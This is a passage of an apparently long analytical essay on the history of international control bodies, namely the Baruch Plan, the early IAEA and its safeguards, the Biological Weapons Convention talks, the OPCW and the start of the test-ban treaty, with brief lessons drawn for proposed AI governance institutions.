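At the end of July, Gromyko said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. He and the American consultants both doubted that inspection alone could provide security. The consultants concluded that an international body should run the dangerous plants, while Gromyko concluded that states should first ban the bomb and then cooperate.

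His plan asked the United States to give up its bombs within three months. In return the Soviet Union, which was working on its own bomb, would make a promise that nobody could yet check. The Otago Daily Times' *Soviet's Proposal* (1946) reported the objection that the ban would come without inspection or sanctions unless the Security Council approved them, which seemed unlikely. Each government had proposed that the other take the larger risk first. Because the United States had bombs to give up and the Soviet Union had only secrets, it was hard to find any order of steps that both would have considered fair.

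### The commission votes

While the diplomats argued, the commission's Scientific and Technical Committee considered whether effective control was technically feasible. It reported in September 1946 that the available scientific facts gave no reason to think otherwise. Soviet scientists had taken part and accepted the finding. The committee did not discuss whether control was politically feasible, and it recommended no particular system. Scientists from both sides had agreed within about three months, but this did little to bring their governments together, because the governments mainly disagreed about who should take which risks.

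In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, arrived in New York sounding conciliatory, then attacked both the plan and Baruch personally. By December the members were discussing the text of their findings, and Gromyko relayed part of such a text in a telegram of 19 December (Wilson Center, 1946). According to this text, a ban on atomic weapons was essential but insufficient by itself, because it could not protect states that obeyed it from those that cheated. On 30 December ten members voted for a report based on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

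The vote did not create anything, because the commission could only report to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Nearly two years after the commission began work, the Soviet delegation complained, according to United Nations records, that the commission could at least have concluded a treaty banning atomic weapons. The Security Council considered the commission's third report on 22 June 1948 (*Three Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Meeting*, 1948), and a Soviet veto blocked approval of the majority plan.

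That autumn the Soviet Union suggested that a ban and a control treaty take effect at the same time. Western governments still considered its version of control too weak, and the General Assembly endorsed the majority plan instead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the General Assembly dissolved the commission in 1952.

### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe, who rely most on Gregg Herken's history *The Winning Weapon*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes.

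One obstacle was the plan's reach. Stalin opposed having foreign missions in the Soviet Union, even just for inspection. Any monitoring strict enough to reassure the Americans would probably have looked to him like a threat to the Soviet state. A body with only inspection powers would have faced the same problem, so the boldness of international ownership doesn't fully explain the plan's failure.

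The order of steps was a serious obstacle but not the only one. By 1948 the Soviet Union no longer insisted that the ban come first, yet the two sides still disagreed about ownership, inspection and the veto. Growing mistrust also made concessions look riskier. The two governments were quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran, and the Americans had discovered Soviet atomic spies, though historians disagree about how much the spying affected American policy.

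There is also strong evidence that neither government wanted an agreement enough to make the concessions it required. After August 1945 Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb, and forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or desirable.

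Zaidi and Dafoe find that the American administration had lost hope by mid-1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda purposes. Many officials wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the larger Soviet army and expected to keep their monopoly for years. Secrecy also distorted their judgement. One military plan from January 1946 assumed that the US Army's air force could use 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven. The historian Shane Maddock treats Baruch's plan as a propaganda ploy from the start. Zaidi and Dafoe mention other likely motives, including Baruch's vanity and a wish to protect the United States if the Soviet Union broke its word.

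It seems most likely that the talks failed because Stalin would have rejected any agreement that stopped his bomb programme, in which case the details of Baruch's plan hardly mattered. But historians know less about Soviet decisions than American ones, and the United States never offered to give up its bombs at the same time as Stalin opened his mines, so nobody can be sure how he would have answered. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking could have rescued the talks. They think success would have required a much larger change, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two equally armed superpowers.

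### How far the case applies to other full-powers bodies

The episode shows that a leading state might propose such a body. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and within a year of using them it officially offered to give them up. But many of the officials behind the offer supported it only on terms that required their country to sacrifice little.

Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) draws lessons for AI from the plan, including that a single powerful monopoly may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. That may be true, but one negotiation that failed for so many reasons is weak evidence for it. The Atomic Development Authority never operated, so the case also cannot show whether owning dangerous plants works better than inspecting them.

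This case is also a problem for supporters of starting small, because the UN Atomic Energy Commission was a small start. The great powers agreed within a few weeks to create it and gave it power only to study and recommend. It ended six years later without gaining any further powers.

In some ways, a full-powers body would be harder to create for AI than for atomic energy. Private companies develop most AI, businesses already use it widely, and no AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima has frightened governments into acting. But the United States and China both have leading developers, while in 1946 only the United States had the bomb. If the gap between those developers is as small as MIRI estimates, the two governments could make similar concessions at the same time more easily than Truman and Stalin could.

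They would still face the problem the Soviet Union had with its uranium, because a government that tells its rival where all its advanced chips are can't take the information back if the deal collapses. Governments could limit the damage by starting with a few sites on each side, though neither would then know what the other had left out. The United States asked for less on its second attempt, when President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech of December 1953 proposed the agency that became the IAEA.

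## Do bodies that begin small grow into their mandates? The first years of the IAEA

In his Atoms for Peace speech to the UN General Assembly, Eisenhower proposed an agency that would work like a bank for nuclear fuel. The nuclear powers would give it some of their uranium and fissile material (material that can sustain a chain reaction). The agency would guard this stock and supply it for peaceful uses such as generating electricity. Eisenhower said the work could begin without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" of trying to agree on worldwide inspection, an issue that had helped defeat the Baruch Plan.

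Supporters of starting small rely heavily on the early years of the IAEA, which opened in 1957. Fischer describes those years in detail in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997). He is frank about the agency's failures, but he saw most of these events from the inside, since he helped negotiate its statute and worked there from 1957 to 1981.

### What the statute allowed

The Soviet Union at first rejected the proposal. In January 1954 it pointed out that peaceful reactors also produce material for bombs, so promoting them everywhere could intensify the arms race. When Soviet foreign minister Molotov repeated this to US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, an American official had to tell Dulles that Molotov understood the technology better than Dulles did. The Soviets later asked how the United States would stop the spread of such material, and the Americans could only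 reply that "ways could be found".

The United States went ahead and drafted a statute with seven friendly governments. In July 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to join the talks and promised the agency 50 kg of uranium-235, the fissile form of uranium. Twelve governments then completed the draft in eight weeks in early 1956, and a conference of 81 nations approved it that October. The statute entered into force on 29 July 1957. The University of Vienna's *The IAEA's Early History* calls the drafting a remarkable act of cooperation between the two rivals.

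The statute gave the agency four main kinds of work:

- supplying nuclear material, equipment and services, and storing the material that governments contributed;
- helping countries, especially poorer ones, with research, training and scientific information;
- setting safety standards;
- applying safeguards, which are the accounting and inspection that check whether anyone is diverting nuclear material or equipment to military use.

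Stoessinger writes in *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (1959) that the founders' plans gave control and development equal importance. On paper, inspectors had strong rights. Where safeguards applied, they could enter any relevant place at any time, see the data and question the staff. If a state broke its agreement, the Board of Governors, the group of member states that ran the agency between annual conferences, had to report the breach to the UN Security Council.

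But a government could join without accepting any inspection. Its only legal duty was to pay its share of the budget. Safeguards applied to projects the agency assisted, or where governments asked for them. At the 1956 conference Thailand, apparently prompted by the United States, proposed that any state should also be able to request safeguards on its own nuclear activities. Some delegates thought this naive because they could not imagine a government volunteering for inspection. The conference accepted the clause anyway, and a drafting committee decided not to bother working out who would pay for such inspections. The clause later became a legal basis for inspecting the entire nuclear programmes of most countries.

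### The plan for the first year

A preparatory commission of 18 states worked from October 1956 until the agency's first General Conference a year later. Paul Jolles, a Swiss diplomat, ran its small staff, who often worked into the early hours, seven days a week. They could copy staff rules and financial regulations from older UN organisations, but they had few precedents for the work programme.

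The commission recommended that the agency begin by helping members work out what nuclear research and techniques they needed. The agency would train people from developing countries, hold scientific conferences, publish information and draw up safety standards, particularly for transporting nuclear materials. The planners were fairly realistic about nuclear power and expected most of the early technical work to be in fields such as medicine and agriculture. They proposed a regular budget of $3,465,000 for 1958, which members would have to fund, and a target of $250,000 in voluntary gifts for fellowships.

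The commission also told the agency to prepare to receive and distribute nuclear fuel and to hire safeguards staff, but it wrote very little about how safeguards would work. Western governments, the Soviet Union and several leading developing countries disagreed so widely about inspection that nobody could predict how many inspectors the agency would need. The commission therefore planned in most detail the work that governments were least likely to oppose.

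### From 1957 to 1962

The General Conference opened in Vienna in October 1957 with 54 member states and closed with 59. The mood was gloomier than in 1953. The Suez and Hungarian crises had worsened relations between the major powers, and delegates were less confident that nuclear power would come soon. Many had expected the first director general to be a scientist from a neutral country, but the United States insisted on Sterling Cole, an American congressman. The Soviet delegation recorded its objection without forcing a vote.

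The agency moved into Vienna's empty Grand Hotel as a temporary headquarters and stayed until 1979. Between October 1957 and June 1958 the Board met 84 times. It argued about who should represent China, which outside organisations could attend, and how closely to control the director general. It spent 25 meetings on whether to hire the first safeguards staff. Ralph Bunche, a senior UN official, said that the Cold War raged more violently at the agency than at the UN.

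The practical work still began. By early summer 1958 the agency had appointed all its key staff, and 13 governments offered a total of 140 fellowships that year. Voluntary gifts came to $124,000, about half the target. In 1959 the agency sent eight experts to member states that had asked for help. It sent 40 in 1960 and 95 in 1961.

| Year | Member states | Staff | Regular budget ($ million) | Technical assistance ($ million) |
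|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 66 | not listed | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 1959 | 70 | 424 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| 1960 | 71 | 465 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| 1965 | 91 | 648 | 7.9 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 101 | 1,081 | 12.3 | 4.2 |

The amounts are not adjusted for inflation, and the 1970 staff count includes maintenance workers, who were not in the earlier counts, so real growth was slower than the growth shown in the table.

In April 1959 the Board approved plans for a laboratory at Seibersdorf, outside Vienna, although the Soviet Union had strongly opposed building one and some Western European governments had hesitated. The United States gave $600,000 towards it. The laboratory opened in 1961, and in January 1962 it sent out its first radioactive reference samples, which hospitals and other laboratories used to check their measuring instruments. According to the IAEA's *History*, a second laboratory opened in Monaco in 1961.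 Its scientists studied how radioactivity affects marine life.

The agency also began drafting international safety standards and codes. Its staff wrote proposals, outside experts reviewed them, and the results went into the programme that the director general submitted to the Board. The WHO and the International Labour Organization were already active in nuclear safety, and in 1956 the UN had set up its own scientific committee on the effects of radiation. The new agency therefore had to negotiate a division of work with several older organisations.

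Safeguards moved much more slowly. In January 1959 the Board approved special rules for safeguarding JRR-3, a Japanese research reactor, and the three tons of Canadian uranium that would fuel it. Japan and Canada wanted to break the deadlock by giving the agency something to safeguard. In 1962 the agency began inspections with an easy case, checking the design of the NORA research reactor in Norway. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) established* lists NORA's power as 3 megawatts, while Fischer describes it as a zero-power reactor, meaning that it produced practically no heat. In the same year the agency agreed to apply safeguards to research reactors in Pakistan, Yugoslavia and the Congo, and the United States volunteered four of its own reactors so that inspectors could test their procedures.

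### Why the fuel bank stayed empty

Fischer, in *Looking back*, an article written for the agency's thirtieth anniversary, lists four tasks that Eisenhower had in mind. None was likely to begin soon when the agency opened, and by 1962 it had made progress on only one of them:

| Hope in 1953 | Position by 1962 |
|---|---|
| Slow the arms race by moving fissile material from weapons stocks into the bank | The agency held no significant stock, and both arsenals had grown |
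| Supply fuel to countries short of electricity | Fuel was plentiful, and buyers dealt directly with governments that had it |
| Check that nuclear supplies served only peaceful purposes | The agency had rules for smaller reactors and had begun inspecting |
| Act as the world's clearing house for nuclear information | UN conferences in 1955 and 1958 had already released most of what was secret |

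The bank failed first as a disarmament plan. The United States promised 5,000 kg of uranium-235 and offered to match whatever others gave. The Soviet Union promised 50 kg and Britain 20 kg. Meanwhile, the American stockpile grew from 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960, and the Soviet one from 50 to 1,700. Fischer calls the bank a "technical fix", because no storage scheme could make the two governments shrink their arsenals before they had decided to.

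The agency's plan to supply nuclear fuel also failed commercially. Several members offered ordinary uranium when the agency asked for contributions, but only tiny amounts reached Vienna, and the agency never needed a store or guards. Nuclear power developed more slowly than the founders had expected, so few countries needed fuel. Those that did found it quicker and no more expensive to buy from a supplier government.

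The United States had proposed the bank, but it also encouraged direct deals, which helped make the bank unnecessary. By the end of 1959 it had nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries. Many members of Congress preferred these agreements because the United States could choose who received its material and inspect it under American rules. An international agency would have had to consider requests from any member, including allies of the Soviet Union. Cole, whom the United States had put in office, criticised its policy but could not change it.

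In its first years, the IAEA grew into only part of its mandate. It expanded quickly in training, laboratories and advice, which required the great powers to give up little. Its bank for nuclear material would have required them to hand over weapons material and control of valuable exports, and it stayed almost empty even as the staff gained experience.

### How governments held up safeguards

India led the opposition to inspection. During the statute talks it objected to safeguards on natural uranium, because countries with their own mines would escape controls that countries without mines had to accept. The draft also applied safeguards to new material made from the original fuel, so the Indian delegate, Homi Bhabha, argued that a country which accepted help at the start of its nuclear programme might never be free of inspection. Several other developing countries compared the rules to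 colonialism. Their complaint was reasonable, since nobody was proposing to inspect the three states that then had nuclear weapons.

The Soviet Union supported India. In June 1958 India proposed that the agency put off creating a safeguards division, but lost the vote 17 to 6. By the early 1960s Soviet representatives were describing safeguards as a spider's web with which capitalists would throttle the nuclear progress of developing countries.

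Fischer traces much of the Soviet attitude to a 1958 agreement between the United States and Euratom, the new nuclear community of six Western European states. The United States agreed to supply reactors and fuel and to let Euratom inspect its own members. Cole sent angry telegrams to the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission and to Eisenhower. The American representative on the IAEA's Board warned that without a compromise "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". The State Department and Eisenhower thought it more important to bind West Germany into a stable Western Europe. The Soviet Union therefore had no prospect of IAEA inspectors in the country whose nuclear industry it distrusted most, and little reason to help build an inspectorate.

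That only partly explains why the Soviet Union hardened its position. Soviet support for strict safeguards had weakened at the 1956 conference, well before the Euratom agreement. The Soviet Union had also lost the argument over an American director general, and its relations with the United States were getting worse. In 1961 Cole's successor, the Swedish scientist Sigvard Eklund, won confirmation by 46 votes to 16. The Soviet delegate, Vassily Emelyanov, walked out and announced that he would neither speak to Eklund nor answer his letters.

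The Board approved its first general safeguards system on 31 January 1961, about 20 months after the staff presented a draft. The system covered reactors with a heat output of up to 100 megawatts, which were mainly used for research. Fischer quotes a description of the document as "one of the most convoluted pieces of verbal expression in history".

Another document, approved that June, set out what inspectors could do. They had to give at least a week's notice of an ordinary inspection, with their names, their time of arrival and the items they would examine. The host state could choose their route into the country, send its own officials with them and refuse a particular inspector. Many governments were shocked at the idea of admitting foreign inspectors at all, and feared industrial and military spying. Once governments had to imagine the visits, they reduced the statute's broad right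 of access to a much narrower set of procedures.

### The Soviet Union changes its mind

In February 1963 the Board agreed without a dissenting vote that the system should also cover larger reactors. India did not object this time, perhaps because it was buying power reactors from the United States and Canada, which both wanted safeguards on their exports. In June the Board provisionally approved the revised rules. The Soviet Union voted in favour, and Emelyanov surprised his colleagues by saying that his country had always regarded safeguards as the agency's most important task.

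Historians and former officials have offered three explanations for the change. Bertrand Goldschmidt, the long-serving French representative on the Board, thought it came mainly from the improvement in American–Soviet relations after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A second possible cause was the Soviet Union's break with China. The Soviet Union had trained Chinese nuclear scientists and helped with their bomb project, and according to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, it had packed a prototype bomb for shipment before cancelling at the last moment. After the break, Soviet leaders could see what nuclear help without controls might lead to.

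Fischer thinks the underlying cause was fear of West Germany's growing nuclear programme. This explanation fits the timing of the wider dispute, but it is an inference about motives. The Soviet Union also could not have been sure in 1963 that IAEA inspectors would ever enter West Germany. All three causes may have contributed, and none depended much on whether the agency had run good training courses or inspected a reactor in Norway.

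The agency's work changed quickly. In September 1963 Japan and the United States placed all American-supplied nuclear plants and fuel in Japan under IAEA safeguards, including two large reactors and 11 smaller facilities. The American government had also decided to support the agency more actively, on the advice of a committee set up by the Kennedy administration. The United States began to insist on IAEA safeguards whenever it signed or renewed a nuclear agreement, except with Euratom. Every partner except Japan objected strongly at first, because they knew the American inspectors and did not want strangers who might come from hostile countries. But they needed American supplies, so they usually agreed.

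### From single reactors to whole countries

A working group rewrote the safeguards rules within a year, and the Board approved the new system in 1965. It was clearer and covered reactors of every size. The Board extended it in 1966 to reprocessing plants, which recover plutonium from used fuel, and in 1968 to fuel factories. The agency had safeguards agreements with 11 states covering 36 reactors by June 1964, and with 32 states covering 78 reactors and four other plants by June 1970. Spending on safeguards rose from $354,000 in 1965 to $1,272,000 in 1970, and its share of the regular budget rose from about 4 to 10 percent.

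Inspectors also practised on harder problems. In August and September 1967, ten of them watched a plant in New York State reprocess ten tons of used uranium fuel. They tested whether their accounting could keep track of all the declared nuclear material, and less than 0.3 percent of what passed through the plant remained unaccounted for. That was a good result, but the operator was cooperating, so the test could not show whether the inspectors would have caught someone trying to deceive them.

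Even so, the 1965 system applied only to particular plants and shipments. A government could put one imported reactor under safeguards and build another without them. France tested its first nuclear weapon in 1960 and China in 1964, and Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states could have nuclear weapons by the mid-1970s. Ireland had been calling since 1958 for a treaty to stop their spread. By 1965 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to negotiate one in Geneva.

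Euratom was again the main difficulty. The first American draft would have let Euratom members keep their own inspection system instead of accepting the IAEA's. The Soviet Union objected that a small group of NATO countries would then be inspecting themselves. Under the eventual compromise, every country without nuclear weapons had to accept IAEA safeguards, but the Euratom countries could negotiate their agreement with the agency as a group.

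The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. Members without nuclear weapons had to place virtually all their nuclear material under safeguards. Those that had already ratified had to begin negotiating safeguards agreements within 180 days. An IAEA committee started work on a model agreement in June 1970 and finished in under nine months, with 48 states taking part.

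The political scientist Lawrence Scheinman, whom Fischer quotes, wrote that the treaty catapulted the agency "from the periphery to the centre" of international politics. By then the agency had been open for more than 12 years. It still had to win over the richest countries the treaty was meant to cover. Its agreement with Euratom took effect only in February 1977, and its agreement with Japan that December.

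### Practice or a bargain between the powers?

Some evidence supports the argument for a modest start, that the agency's early work built the skill it later needed. Before the treaty took effect, inspectors had worked in several countries and tested their methods at a reprocessing plant. Between 1967 and 1969, outside experts helped the agency work out how to account for nuclear material moving through a whole national industry. Fischer says that applying the 1965 rules did much to prepare the agency for the treaty. In 1970 governments could draw on an existing staff and tested procedures, much as the negotiators of the nuclear test ban could draw on the seismologists' trials.

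Most of the IAEA's early work was in areas other than safeguards, such as fellowships, isotope research and hospital standards. In 1965 safeguards still took less than a twentieth of the regular budget. The other work was useful to the countries that received it and probably kept many governments interested in the agency, but nobody learned from it how to detect a diverted fuel rod. That experience came from applying safeguards in a few states that volunteered for them when most states had no duty to accept them.

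The dates suggest that agreement between the great powers mattered more than the staff's expertise. Governments needed 20 months to approve rules for small reactors while the two powers were quarrelling, but they wrote a much broader set in about a year once the Soviet Union had changed its position. The agency had carried out its first inspection only two years before, so its staff had hardly had time to become expert.

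Euratom also shows that building an inspectorate need not take long when the governments involved want one. It came into existence in January 1958, and Fischer reports that it was already applying a comprehensive safeguards system while the IAEA was still arguing about whether to have one. The two organizations used very similar legal language. Euratom's task was politically easier, though, because it had only six members, all on the same side in the Cold War and all wanting American fuel.

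The agency's skills also did not win it new work when the great powers opposed its taking that work on. In 1958, when experts were discussing how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests, the IAEA seemed an obvious choice. It was the only global nuclear organisation, and developing countries would have welcomed inspecting the nuclear powers for once. But Western governments insisted that it should deal only with peaceful uses, and they did not count monitoring a test ban as one.

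The bargain therefore seems to have determined whether and when the agency received serious inspection work. Earlier practice affected how quickly and competently it could do that work. If the IAEA had not existed, the great powers might have created a separate inspectorate in 1968. That would have taken time, and they might have struggled to agree on its membership and headquarters, so the existing agency was still worth having.

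The IAEA is also a poor model for some of the small bodies people now propose. It had 424 staff in 1959, about six times as many as Robinson plans for his AI agency. It started with more than 50 member states and a wide mandate, and was small mainly in the powers it used.

The wide mandate proved important because Thailand's clause, which allowed inspections at a state's request, let the IAEA inspect entire national programmes without a change to its statute. The Board and member states did amend the statute before and after 1970, but to change who sat on the Board. A founder who expects governments to want stronger controls later could write a founding text that lets the body inspect any state that consents, even if none does in the first year.

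### What happens to most organisations

The IAEA's survival is only one case, so it is weak evidence about a new body's chances. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020), in *Death of International Organizations*, studied more than 500 intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 and found that over a third had ceased to exist. In *What Kills International Organisations?* (2021), she reports that the immediate cause was often an outside shock such as a war, and that organisations were more likely to die if they were new, had few members or lacked strong central structures. Founders who start with a small coalition and a light secretariat should therefore expect a higher risk than the IAEA's history suggests.

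In *Institutional Design for a Post-Liberal Order* (2021), Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra studied 150 international organisations between 1815 and 2014. They used survival analysis to estimate how the risk of ending at a given age varied with an organisation's features. Of the institutional features they tested, only the size of the secretariat had a statistically significant link with survival. Larger secretariats may help because officials can find new tasks or allies when members lose interest. The IAEA's staff did something like this when they expanded training and isotope work after the fuel bank failed.

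Cause and effect may be reversed here, as with Gray's finding about talented staff, because governments give more staff to organisations they already value. A founder who hired 400 people for a body that no major power wanted could spend a lot of money and still fail.

Survival is also a low standard. Even Gray's measure, which separates active organisations from "zombies", would not show whether a body was doing the job people most wanted it to do. In 1960 the IAEA had 71 members, a growing budget and hundreds of scientists abroad on fellowships, but it had not inspected a single reactor. It would have counted as healthy on a measure of activity, even though it offered almost no reassurance to anyone worried about the spread of nuclear weapons.

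The IAEA's later growth did not settle that question either. In 1991 the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme showed that a country could accept the treaty's safeguards and still hide work from inspectors, who had normally visited only the places it declared. Governments then strengthened the system. To learn how often bodies that begin small get even this far, imperfect as the result is, researchers would need to record the powers each body actually used in its first year and again ten or fifteen years later. The sample would have to include failures such as the UN Atomic Energy Commission.

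## Must a treaty come before the work? Biological weapons, chemical weapons and nuclear tests

The IAEA does most of its inspections under the non-proliferation treaty, but it inspected its first reactor eight years before that treaty took effect. With other treaties, governments did things in a different order. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 but has never had an inspectorate. For chemical weapons, governments spent four years preparing an inspectorate so that it could start work as soon as the treaty took effect. They also built most of a worldwide network for detecting nuclear tests, although the test-ban treaty has never entered into force.

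### Biological weapons: a treaty with almost no staff

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention may not develop, produce, stockpile or transfer biological weapons. The convention's founders set up no organisation or inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can consult that member or complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes.

The Soviet Union broke the convention on a huge scale. Its secret Biopreparat programme ran from 1973 to 1991, employed more than 50,000 people and stockpiled germs that cause anthrax and smallpox, according to Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*. Western governments learned how large it was only after insiders began defecting in 1989. Wasil and colleagues blame the lack of verification. No international body was looking for the programme, although inspectors might have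 missed it anyway, as IAEA inspectors missed Iraq's nuclear programme.

Since 1987 members of the Biological Weapons Convention have had a political commitment to report every year on their laboratories, biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants. Nobody checks the reports, and many governments don't send one.

In 1991 members asked a group of government experts whether verification was technically possible. The group, known as VEREX, met four times in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 possible measures, from monitoring scientific publications to taking samples inside laboratories. It concluded that no single measure would be enough but that some combinations could help. Verification is difficult partly because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment. A small culture can also grow into a dangerous quantity within days, so there may be no large stockpile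 to find.

Members then tried to negotiate a protocol, working from 1995 in a body called the Ad Hoc Group. By spring 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had assembled a compromise text of about 200 pages. Under this draft, governments would have declared their most relevant facilities, and a new organisation would have visited some of them and investigated suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks stopped.

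The American ambassador, Donald Mahley, said that a cheat could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". Wasil and colleagues also report American concern about companies' proprietary information. These objections were hard to meet together, because inspectors who can search more places also learn more secrets.

The protocol talks left almost nothing practical behind, because the new organisation would have begun work only after governments had adopted the protocol. When the text failed, there were no trained inspectors or approved laboratories to keep. In 2006 members agreed on a much smaller body, an Implementation Support Unit with three full-time staff inside the UN's disarmament office. The unit prepares meetings, handles the annual reports and helps members with administration, but it can't investigate anyone. In 2022 governments "modestly reinforced"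 it, in the words of the United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes Outcome Document for Biological Weapons Convention’s Ninth Review Conference*.

### The talks that may end in December 2026

The same 2022 conference created a working group to strengthen the convention. The group covers seven topics, including compliance and verification, and is meant to recommend two new mechanisms, one to review scientific developments and one to help members cooperate on peaceful biology. It decides by consensus, so any member can block the result. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a daily record kept by the observer Richard Guthrie, describes broad support for the draft but objections from Iran and Russia. In August 2026 the United States also resisted some of the wording, including on whether donors outside the convention, such as the European Union, could pay into a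 fund for cooperation.

CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting of States* (2025) recorded that the group failed to adopt a final report in December 2025. An extra session in February did not produce one either, and the ninth session ended on 21 August 2026 with only a procedural report. By then delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

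That figure makes the talks look closer to success than they may be. Delegates accept each paragraph on the assumption that they will later accept the whole document. If they don't, the agreed paragraphs bind nobody. On the first day of the August session, some delegations refused in the formal meeting to accept wording they had already approved informally. The last session is due on 7–11 December, which leaves five working days. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

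Fifty-one years after the convention took effect, even agreement on the draft would not create an inspectorate, because its verification part only concerns what later discussions might cover. The chairman wants decisions that the 2027 review conference can carry out immediately, since otherwise they may have to wait until the next conference in 2032.

Guthrie defends the convention against the charge that it is simply weak. Biological weapons did not spread as widely as many people feared, and he gives the convention much of the credit. It probably helped make them disreputable. But armies also had other reasons to avoid them, including the risk to their own troops, and without inspections it is hard to know how many governments obeyed.

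### Chemical weapons: an inspectorate prepared in advance

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in Paris in January 1993, and 130 states signed within three days. Unlike the biological convention, it required declarations, set deadlines for destroying weapons, and created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to carry out routine inspections. It would enter into force 180 days after the 65th ratification, but no earlier than January 1995.

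The signatories also set up a preparatory commission, which first met in The Hague in February 1993 and had a provisional secretariat under the British diplomat Ian Kenyon. The treaty gave inspectors the right to enter declared plants, but someone still had to write the declaration forms, choose the equipment and decide how to protect companies' secrets. Groups of national experts drafted these procedures, along with rules on inspectors' health and safety.

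The secretariat also had to prepare laboratories, because if inspectors accuse a state of making nerve gas, the evidence has to come from laboratories that other states trust. It equipped its own laboratory and equipment store at Rijswijk, near The Hague, and organised tests in which national laboratories had to identify undisclosed chemicals in samples. Future inspectors attended courses in several countries and rehearsed inspections at working chemical plants.

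The planners' main difficulty was that nobody knew when the 65th ratification would come. If they hired inspectors too early, members would pay for people with nothing to inspect, but if they hired too late, the treaty would be in force with nobody to apply it. They had first prepared for 1995, but Hungary deposited the 65th ratification only on 31 October 1996. That set the treaty's entry into force for 29 April 1997 and gave the commission 180 days to finish recruiting and training staff.

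The fixed date also put pressure on governments that had not ratified, because a country that stayed out would have no seat on the OPCW's council and no nationals among its inspectors. The US Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect, and Russia ratified it that November. The deadline gave supporters in Washington a strong argument for voting in April, though it was not the only reason for either country's decision.

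The commission was much better at technical preparation than at settling disputes. It left the OPCW with unresolved issues, such as how to treat old weapons made before 1946 and how much of a controlled chemical a mixture must contain before a company has to declare it. For one group of toxic chemicals, governments did not agree on that limit until 2009. They also still disagreed about parts of the procedure for challenge inspections, which one member can request when it suspects another of breaking the treaty. Governments had little reason to concede these points in a temporary body that needed everyone's agreement, especially since the OPCW's members would still have to approve the results.

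### The OPCW's first three years

The OPCW opened with 87 member states and began inspecting in June 1997, little more than a month after the treaty took effect. The IAEA had taken almost five years to begin inspecting. Preparation explains only part of the difference, because the OPCW's members had already accepted a duty to be inspected and most of the IAEA's had not.

Members had 30 days to declare any chemical weapons and the factories that had made them. Four countries declared stocks totalling about 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Most of it belonged to Russia and the United States, whose programmes were well known. India's declaration was a surprise, because India had signed a joint statement with Pakistan in 1992 that was widely understood to mean that neither had chemical weapons. The fourth country, South Korea, asked the OPCW to keep its identity confidential. India disclosed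 its stocks because a treaty it had ratified required it to, and a scientific panel could hardly have discovered them.

Many other members sent their declarations late or incomplete. The most damaging delay was by the United States. Congress did not pass the law needed to collect information from private companies until October 1998, and the government did not submit its industrial declarations until spring 2000. For three years, inspectors visited chemical companies in Europe and Asia but none in the United States. The law also let the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds, although the treaty contains no such exception.

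Inspectors carried out several hundred visits in the first three years, mostly to places connected with weapons rather than to ordinary industry. They also had to stay at destruction plants while the plants were running, which took up much of their time. Nobody requested a challenge inspection, although on paper this is one of the strongest powers in arms control. Wasil and colleagues explain that the accused state can't refuse the inspection, and that the council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

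Each country with chemical weapons had to destroy 1 percent of its most dangerous ones by 29 April 2000. India, South Korea and the United States did so. Russia, which had the largest stockpile, about 40,000 tonnes, had neither the money nor a working destruction plant. It asked for more time, and the members agreed. By then the four countries had destroyed less than a tenth of the declared total.

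The OPCW was also running short of money. Its four years of preparation had produced manuals and trained staff but no reliable income. Some members paid their contributions late. Countries with chemical weapons were supposed to reimburse the cost of inspections, and the budget counted these payments as income before they arrived. By 2001 the OPCW was so short of money that it cut back its inspections.

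The OPCW still did most of its main job eventually. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023, 11 years after the treaty's final deadline. Undeclared weapons were harder to deal with. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons, and OPCW members suspended some of Syria's rights in April 2021.

### Nuclear tests: the network came first

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. It will enter into force 180 days after 44 named states have ratified it. The negotiators chose states that had nuclear power or research reactors at the time, because several nuclear powers didn't want to give up testing while a country such as India remained free to test.

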